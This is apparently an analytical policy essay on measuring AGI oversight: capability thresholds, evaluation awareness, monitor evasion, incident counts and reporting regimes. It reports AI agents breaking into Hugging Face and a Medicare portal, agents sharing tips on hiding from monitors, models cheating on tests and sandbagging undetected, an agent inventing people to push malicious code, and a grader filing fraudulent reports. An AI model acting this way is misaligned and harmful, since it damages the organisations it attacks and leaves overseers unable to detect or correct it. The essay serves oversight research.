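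Still, the threshold did constrain OpenAI. After its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It held back its largest training run until 28 August while it tightened security. It also limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its actions. Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of this monitoring at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

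Two days after the designation, OpenAI released Astra, having concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework sets no figure for that standard either. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting past this layer at least once. Other layers might catch them, and real attempts aren't independent, so we can't infer much from the refusal rate about the probability of a successful attack. ailabwatch had already complained, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the 2025 text generally gave no level of assurance for the safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

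The designation still appears in the system card (the public report on a model's tests) that OpenAI (2026) amended on 29 September, but OpenAI's procedures have changed more. It was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Constantin. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. A legislature comparing OpenAI's 2027 record with its 2025 record would be comparing decisions made under different rules.

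### Three answers to one measurement

Even a test with a numerical result can produce several numbers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

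When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes cheated by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Another way of scoring the cheating gave 71 hours. METR didn't regard any of these figures as robust.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap is a year and a half of progress. If a remit required stronger safeguards once a model could do a 40-hour task, Sol would be well short of the threshold under one scoring rule and well past it under the other two. By comparison, the British statisticians' vehicle tax error did not change what the Governor had to do.

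METR could fix a rule for scoring cheating in advance, as statisticians do, so that nobody could pick the convenient answer afterwards, but the answer could still be wrong. A model that cheats on a task may well have been able to do it honestly, so counting every instance as a failure could understate its ability, while counting them all as successes credits it with work it didn't do. There are also few tasks this long, so a handful of results can shift the curve a lot.

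*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the numbers are also unstable because a model's abilities depend on the prompt, the tools it can use and the software around it. A price collector can record the price of a loaf without affecting it, but a tester who gives a model better tools gets a higher score from the same model. A company that would rather stay below a threshold therefore has a reason not to look for those tools.

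### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported how often the reasoning that models write out before they act mentioned that the situation might be a test. During one training run, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

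Their experiments also suggested that awareness of being tested changed the results. When the researchers altered the model's reasoning so that it thought it was being tested, it misbehaved less, and when they removed such thoughts, it misbehaved more. Their training method cut one model's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4%, but they acknowledged that some of the improvement might come from the model recognising the tests.

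Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the rate is 7.9%, and if it recognises 90%, the rate is 1%. A board could therefore report steady progress to a legislature over several years while the model's conduct outside the tests stayed the same. The model's written reasoning gives only a rough idea of how often it recognises tests, because it may recognise one without writing so.

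Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects it to increase further as models improve.

### Fifty-six per cent and zero

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would repeat it. The company took the hardest tasks from the original hacking test and planted decoys, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a second test, an automatic reviewer had just refused to let the model do something, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

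A fall from 56% to zero is too large to be chance unless there were very few tests, and a public body would be pleased to report it. But by the 3/*n* rule, a hundred tests with no failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which matters because companies run models like these millions of times. The two rates also can't rule out that Astra is better than Sol at spotting a decoy.

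OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. These tasks came from ordinary work, so the models had less reason to think they were being tested. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

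Those two findings make the flags hard to interpret. If the monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if Astra misbehaved just as often. OpenAI responds that the evasion appeared mostly when it told the model to evade, and that its alignment tests as a whole show Astra breaking fewer rules. That reading is reasonable and probably accounts for most of the change. But if a board published only the number of flags, MPs couldn't tell whether a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better.

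Outsiders are starting to check some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to unreleased models, training data and staff. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. But OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed what each would examine.

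### Safety scores that rise with ability

A more basic problem is that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined dozens of models' results on standard ability tests into a single capability score for each model, then compared these with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. A well-known test of truthfulness and one of moral judgement both had correlations of around 0.8 with capability, so a company could improve its "safety" results by training a bigger model. By contrast, more capable models had worse safety results on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more.

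This is an extreme case of the multitask problem. If the board is judged by a test of truthfulness, the easiest way for it to raise the score may be to approve a larger training run, which is the decision it exists to scrutinise. A remit could instead set a target for the score relative to what the model's capability would predict. If capability and the score have a correlation of 0.8, capability accounts for 64% of the variation in scores between models, so the adjusted figure would use only the remaining 36%, some of which is noise.

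*Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that many lacked a clear definition of what they were meant to measure. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. These criticisms apply to ability tests as well as safety tests, so the capability score that Ren and colleagues used as a yardstick is also less reliable than it looks.

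Graded scorecards rely on people's judgement of a company's overall conduct rather than on any single benchmark. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has called for a pause in AI development. A panel of independent experts reviews evidence on about three dozen indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release, and awards US-style letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies were in the D range. No company scored above a D on preparing for the risk of extinction.

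Legislators could easily understand such grades, and the companies don't grade themselves. But the grades measure policies and disclosures, many of which a company can improve by publishing a document. They also depend on the weight the panel gives each indicator. A more specialised scorecard, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave companies' frameworks overall scores of 8% to 35%, but a framework can score well and still fail in practice. Nobody has yet compared grades with later accidents, so it is unclear whether a company with a C+ is less dangerous than one with a D. The C+ company may be more dangerous if its models are far more capable.

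### Who can move the line

AI companies change their own safety targets, whereas the Bank of England had to accept its new target when Gordon Brown changed the British inflation index in 2003. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

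One reason Anthropic gave was that capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the science of testing was not good enough to settle whether they had crossed it. Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would encourage governments to act, but governments mostly had not. It said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against the best-funded state hackers. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its rivals carried on.

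Critics think the company gave up the part of the policy that mattered. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, discusses complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including the loss of "unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model and filtering biology questions aggressively.

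Both sides have a point. Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give something up for safety. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November the company delayed the start of training for its next frontier models by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to. Calvin objects that outsiders can no longer predict when it will make such sacrifices. A pledge to pause is most useful when a rival is close behind, which is when the rewritten policy releases the company from it. This is the time-inconsistency problem again, with a company in the government's position, though Anthropic was honest enough to announce the change.

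Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its August report. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* story, reports that the company activated part of the policy in November, so the policy evidently still has some force. Anthropic also sets its own goals. In February 2026 it aimed to build, by January 2027, a way of finding holes in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal as completed on 6 October. Anthropic keeps the old wording online, so anyone can compare the promise with the claimed result, but the company chose the goal and the comparison, and judged for itself whether it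 had succeeded.

OpenAI similarly allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025. Companies can still make these choices under current law. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they can still rewrite it. OpenAI (2026) has written a separate document linking its practices to the Californian and European rules.

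### One number for every company

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, proposed tracking how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, as a single measure that could apply across the industry. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from the ones before it. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token that actually appeared, the model's log-perplexity over *N* tokens is −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ. A lower value means better predictions.

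GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they reach some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

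Capability thresholds cover only the abilities that somebody thought to test. Perplexity has one advantage over every test discussed so far, because it appears to improve along with abilities that nobody predicted. It could therefore give some warning of the unknown hazards that a board judged by published tests would neglect.

Pachocki acknowledges perplexity's drawbacks. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores aren't comparable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in score will mean bigger gains in ability. Most seriously, perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after the initial training on text, such as teaching step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model much more capable.

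That last gap would matter much more once the number became a limit. A company approaching 0.70 could stop there and put its computing power into later stages of training, much as British banks moved lending into forms that the money figures missed. It could also train on less text resembling the test set, which would worsen its score without making the model much less capable. Pachocki answers that research teams have worked hard to improve perplexity for years, and it has kept tracking general intelligence. But those teams wanted better models, so unlike a company trying to stay within a limit, they had no reason to separate the score from the ability it tracks.

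OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026, citing TechCrunch). A standard body of text that no company had seen could solve that, but only until it leaked. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) welcomes perplexity as one measure among several. It also quotes a METR staff member who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing development but prefers it to counting computing power, since much recent progress has come from using the same computing power more efficiently. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom, the company didn't specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would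 do.

### What an imperfect test is good for

The argument for keeping these measures is that a board has to decide something, and a flawed test is usually better than none. If a model produces a working attack during an ability test, that shows it has the ability, even if the benchmark is flawed. A clean result could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test missed it.

Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and it won't approve the model if the chance is above 5%. A test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is there, and never gives a false alarm. A positive result therefore means the model has the ability. A clean result lowers the chance to 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%, so the board can approve. Now suppose the model sometimes recognises the test and underperforms, so the test detects the ability only 40% of the time.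 A clean result then lowers the chance only to 0.06/0.96, or 6.3%, and the board should refuse or look for better evidence. The weaker test is still useful if the board knows how weak it is. But if the board still assumes an 80% detection rate, it will approve a model whose risk is above its limit.

This defence works for a board that uses tests as one source of evidence among several, as the Bank of England uses money figures. It is much weaker if a legislature wants to judge the board by those tests, because the board would then have a reason to prefer tests that models pass.

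| | Capability threshold | Misbehaviour rate | Safety benchmark | Perplexity limit | Graded scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publicly observable** | Partly, since details could help attackers | Partly | Yes | No, OpenAI's test text is private | Yes |
| **Frequent** | With each major model | With each major model | With each major model | With each major model | About twice a year |
| **Independently measured** | Rarely | Outside assessors are starting | Often, for released models | No | Yes, though partly from companies' documents |
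| **Responsive** | Yes | Yes | Yes, but also to sheer ability | Yes | Yes, sometimes to paperwork alone |
| **Faithful** | Only for the abilities tested | Doubtful if models recognise tests | Often poor | Misses gains from later training | Unknown |
| **Agreed level** | Each company sets its own | None | None | None yet | None |

Capability thresholds work best if a legislature does not treat them as targets. Inflation of 3.6% misses the target, but Astra reaching the Critical level was not a failure, because OpenAI was trying to build a more capable model. The threshold worked more like the 3% inflation line that triggers an open letter, because crossing it meant that OpenAI had to stop, strengthen its safeguards and explain itself.

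For inflation, the Chancellor sets the 3% threshold and the statistics office reports when inflation crosses it. A legislature could do something similar for an AGI board by writing the thresholds into its remit and having a public laboratory run the tests. According to Mathur, Amodei has proposed a similar law, under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test new models and regulators could block their training or release. The laboratory would still have to decide how to score a model that cheats, and on METR's figures for Sol, that choice alone could determine whether the board had to explain a breach.

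## Could the number of AI incidents be the target?

Even a public laboratory would struggle to score a model that cheats on a test, or to tell whether a model had recognised the test. Legislators could avoid these problems by counting incidents in which models have harmed people or organisations. Catastrophes are too rare for a yearly count to be useful, but there were dozens of smaller incidents in 2026. An AGI board's remit could set a yearly limit on incidents, much as some governments set targets for road deaths.

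A usable count would need an agreed definition of an incident and a denominator, such as the number of runs (separate attempts at a task) in which an incident could have happened. Somebody would also have to find the incidents and be willing to report them.

### What counts as one incident

About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) The Jerusalem Post reported the figure of 700 from an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. A statistician could record one break-in or about 700 misbehaving agents. They could also defend recording three break-ins, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents got into the systems of a customer of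 Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm, and into a user's account on another service.

A case involving a public wiki is even harder to count. Outside researchers found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki, swapping tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Fortune (2026) reported that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, which later confirmed the incident. The agents didn't break in, since anyone may edit the wiki, and nobody seems to have suffered measurable harm. Depending on the definition, the case could count as more than 15,000 incidents, one incident or none.

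Published totals for OpenAI vary just as much. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's public log listed 19 incidents in mid-October. ITPro reported that California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. All three figures could be right, because they count different things.

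The public databases don't agree on a unit either. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates "incidents", where harm has occurred, from "hazards", where harm is plausible. When OpenAI disbanded the team that oversaw catastrophic risks, the monitor's software classed the news as a hazard, as OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) shows. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and had 44 entries in June 2026.

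A legislature could set the counting rule by law, for example by counting each outside organisation whose systems an agent enters without permission. The total would then be at least three, including Hugging Face. The wiki would not be counted, even though agents teaching each other to evade monitors may be the more worrying sign.

### Out of how many

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published both an incident count and the number of test runs it came from. In July 2026, AISI set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer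 refused.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, would be about 4% to 15%. But one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Because one agent's misbehaviour made the others' more likely, the true uncertainty is wider than that range.

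The incident rate also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol had incidents in one of 35 runs (3%), while Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had them in nine of 43 (21%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 36%). Five other models had none in 44 runs between them. AISI could have reported 3% by testing only GPT-5.6 Sol, or 21% by testing only Mythos 5, instead of the 8% average.

None of these is a real-world rate. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and the public doesn't get these models with either change. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. So the 8% figure can't be used to predict 80 million attacks in a billion ordinary runs. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

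Correcting for the test conditions isn't simple, because some may raise the rate while others lower it. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents thought they were in a fictional scenario. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models that recognise tests to behave better in them.

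An incident rate for a whole project would need a much larger denominator, and the project would control it. OpenAI's search for past incidents covered billions of runs. A hundred incidents in a billion runs is one in 10 million, and a project could halve that rate by launching another billion trivial runs. Statisticians avoid this problem with inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. OpenAI does something similar when it has different models continue a fixed set of past conversations. That makes the models comparable, but the set contains only the kinds of work people have already given models. The models may also notice that the responses to their actions are simulated.

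### The time it takes to find out

The Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. The agent had been researching medical spending, and it retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

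| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in San Francisco) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office finds out | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

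Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone, and that this was a mistake. The government also lost time, because OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first rated the impact as low. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

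A count for April to June, sent to Australian MPs in early July, would therefore have left out the Medicare breach, which OpenAI did not yet know about. Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's log happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. A monthly series built from the log would show a surge in the autumn, when OpenAI was searching its records, and the summer figures would keep being revised upwards. A late discovery could double an incident count, whereas the April 2025 error in British inflation changed the figure by 0.1 percentage points.

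Detection can be much faster. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July. Its security team noticed strange traffic on the morning of the 28th and shut the tests down within an hour. But AISI was relying on general monitoring, which caught the misbehaviour only because an agent used Tor, a network that disguises the origin of traffic.

Project staff can't read billions of runs, so they use other models to look for misbehaviour, and those models make mistakes. When an OpenAI agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, the automated grader marked some of its responses correct. Forlini reports that on 6 October a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

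Ecologists have a way to estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose a project finds 40 incidents, and outside investigators, searching the same records separately, find 20, of which 10 are also on the project's list. The project has found half of the outsiders' incidents. If it also found half of all incidents, the total is about 80. This estimate will usually be too low, because the two searches will tend to find the same obvious cases and miss the same hidden ones. Even so, legislators could use it to see how much the project's count depended on how thoroughly it searched. The investigators would need full access to the project's records.

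### What the law makes companies report

European law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under the accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadlines start when the company becomes aware, so the 54 days when OpenAI was unaware would not count. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, and the wiki incident fits none of the categories cleanly.

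California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its emergency services office. The law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The breaches at Hugging Face and Medicare, which hurt nobody physically, would probably not qualify. In November a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended reporting more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours.

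No official total exists yet. *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that California's emergency services office will publish its first annual summary of incidents in 2027, with companies' names removed. Anonymity protects the companies that report, but it means legislators couldn't use the summary to judge any one of them. The best-known unofficial count, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on press reports. It recorded 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before, but nobody knows how much of the rise was due to journalists paying more attention.

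OpenAI has set itself tighter rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, which lets any employee flag a case for investigation. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing some investigation within 12, but it sets no deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Hugging Face case would have been one of the complex ones. OpenAI also decides which cases to disclose. It describes the framework as a first step towards an industry standard, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

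Reports can be late even when the law sets a deadline. Services Australia, the agency that OpenAI kept waiting, must itself tell the national privacy regulator about data breaches. Auditors found that it had sent 117 of 165 notices at least 50 days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

### Why a target would reward silence

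Suppose a project has 100 incidents in a year and finds 20% of them, so it reports 20. The next year it has only 50 incidents, but better monitoring finds 60% of them, so it reports 30. If the remit had set a limit of 25 reported incidents, the board would have passed in the first year and failed in the second, even though the project had become safer.

The search for past incidents is also expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having models review about 50 petabytes of records. A board with a limit on reported incidents would be paying that much to find incidents that count against it. It could keep the number down without lying by spending the money on something else.

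METR's catalogue shows how ranking companies by incident count would penalise candour. Of its 24 entries from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. By that count, Anthropic would look seven times as dangerous as OpenAI, and companies that published nothing would look safest. METR warns that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. OpenAI likewise says that its published cases are not evidence of how often its models misbehave, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

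Hospitals have the same problem. The management scholar Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better teamwork to make fewer drug errors, but in a 1996 study she found that they had higher recorded error rates. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes.

### How pilots report their mistakes

Aviation regulators dealt with this by promising not to punish people for reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

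The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the scheme since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA removes names and identifying details, warns the industry if the hazard is urgent and adds the account to a public database. The FAA can't use the report as evidence against its author. If the pilot unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

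NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives more than 100,000 reports a year, but regulators don't treat that as a sign that flying is getting more dangerous. NASA warns users that the database can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. Regulators can accept that limitation because investigators also count crashes, which airlines can't hide.

An AGI project could copy aviation's reporting scheme. Engineers could report near misses to a body with no power to punish them, and two companies have already shared incidents with METR anonymously. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives other companies good reason to prefer that route. The immunity would need limits, as it does in aviation. A break-in at Hugging Face, for example, is more like a crash than like a misread instruction, and its victims are entitled to know who was responsible. But the number of reports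 could not be the target, because the scheme works only if nobody holds that number against the people who send them. Aviation can also measure its crash rate, but an AGI project would have no equivalent.

### The nuclear dashboard and the hole in the lid

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses something much closer to a target. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, the operator of each reactor reports a set of performance indicators every quarter, and the NRC publishes them with colour ratings. One indicator is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year's running. Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. Inspectors' findings are also rated by colour. As a plant's ratings worsen, the NRC inspects it more often and can eventually order it to close.

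The count of unplanned reactor shutdowns meets many of the requirements for a usable count. Its definition is fixed, it is divided by hours of operation, and everyone knows the consequences of a bad result in advance. Plant operators compile the figures, but NRC inspectors check them, and an unplanned shutdown is hard to hide from the grid operator.

In March 2002, workers repairing cracks in the reactor vessel's lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the coolant from bursting out.

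The dashboard had shown no warning because the leakage indicator turned from green to white only when a leak reached half the limit in the plant's licence. Unexplained leakage had risen several-fold since the mid-1990s, but only to about 0.2 gallons a minute, and the limit was 1 gallon. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC had inspected the plant less because it considered the owner a good performer. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over the year, 60 times the regulator's benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

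For more than two years, rust particles had been clogging the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, and staff were changing the filters every day or two instead of every month, but no indicator covered this. The owner had also told the NRC that its past inspections of the lid were more thorough than they were. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator.

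Davis-Besse is one failure in more than two decades of the system, and the indicators may well have prevented others by directing inspectors to troubled plants. But the NRC judged it the most dangerous condition at any American reactor in those years, and it developed in a part of the plant that the indicators barely measured. An AGI board whose indicators were all green would run the same risk of missing a serious problem, and its inspectors would have much less experience of where else to look.

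### Do near misses predict disasters?

Davis-Besse was a near miss. The case for counting AI incidents rests largely on the belief that small failures are early signs of large ones. The best-known version of this belief is a triangle that Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, published in 1931. He estimated that for every serious workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Managers took this to mean that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents.

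The evidence since then has been poor. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. BP's injury rate, which mostly reflected slips and falls, had improved, and a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded that the company had mistaken this for evidence that its processes were safe. In a more direct test, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared American airlines in 2000 and found that those with more non-fatal incidents did not have higher passenger death rates and, if anything, had lower ones.

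Near misses predict disasters when the mechanism is the same and only luck separates the outcomes, as with the ridge in Virginia. OpenAI had a warning of this kind. According to Axios, a team inside the company saw an agent using an improvised message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission, about a month before a security alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to agents using the board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. The attack on Hugging Face followed two weeks later. Somebody needed to understand what the agents were doing, and a count of two minor incidents wouldn't have helped with that.

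The NRC has a better method than counting incidents. For each serious event at a reactor, its analysts estimate the probability that the event would have ended in core damage, given what had already gone wrong and what still worked. The Davis-Besse event therefore counts as 0.006 of a core-damage accident. If such events added up to 0.05 of an accident over 1,000 reactor-years, the implied rate would be 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. This method uses information from near misses that a record of zero accidents leaves out, and it prevents a large number of trivial events from outweighing a grave one.

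To do the same for the Hugging Face break-in, analysts would need to know what else would have had to fail before it became a catastrophe, and how likely each failure was. Nobody has such a risk model. METR has made a start by grading incidents according to how much oversight it would have taken to stop them. It judged that some were close in severity to what agents would need to set up a small copy of themselves outside anyone's control, but that agents were far from able to keep such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down. These grades go out of date quickly, because the same incident with a more capable model next year would deserve a higher weight.

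### Incident counts against the six tests

| | Company's public log | Reports required by law | Confidential reports | Weighted near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publicly observable** | Yes | At most a yearly summary | Yes, without names | Partly, since details could help attackers |
| **Frequent** | Yes, but months late | To officials, within days of discovery | Yes | Perhaps yearly |
| **Independently measured** | No | No, companies report on themselves | No, though a neutral body runs the scheme | Only if outsiders have the records |
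| **Responsive** | Yes, but also to how hard the company looks | Rarely, because the bar is high | Rises as people come to trust the scheme | Yes |
| **Faithful** | Weakly | Only for severe harm | Good for finding hazards, not for measuring them | Best of the four, if the model is right |
| **Agreed level** | None | None | None, and more reports may be better | None, though it could borrow a risk threshold |

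Zero is the only target for serious incidents that most people would accept, but it also creates the strongest incentive not to report them. A board could report zero by preventing every incident or by never looking for any, and MPs would see the same figure either way.

Legislators could avoid part of this problem by measuring the share of known incidents that outsiders discovered before the project disclosed them. Outside researchers exposed the wiki, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself. A project could lower that share by looking harder for incidents and disclosing them sooner, which is what the public would want. But the figure would be based on a handful of cases a year and would depend on how many outsiders were looking. A project that kept its systems secret could also get a perfect score of zero, because outsiders would have nothing to find if its agents never touched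 anyone else's computers.

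## Can the benefit half of the mandate be measured?

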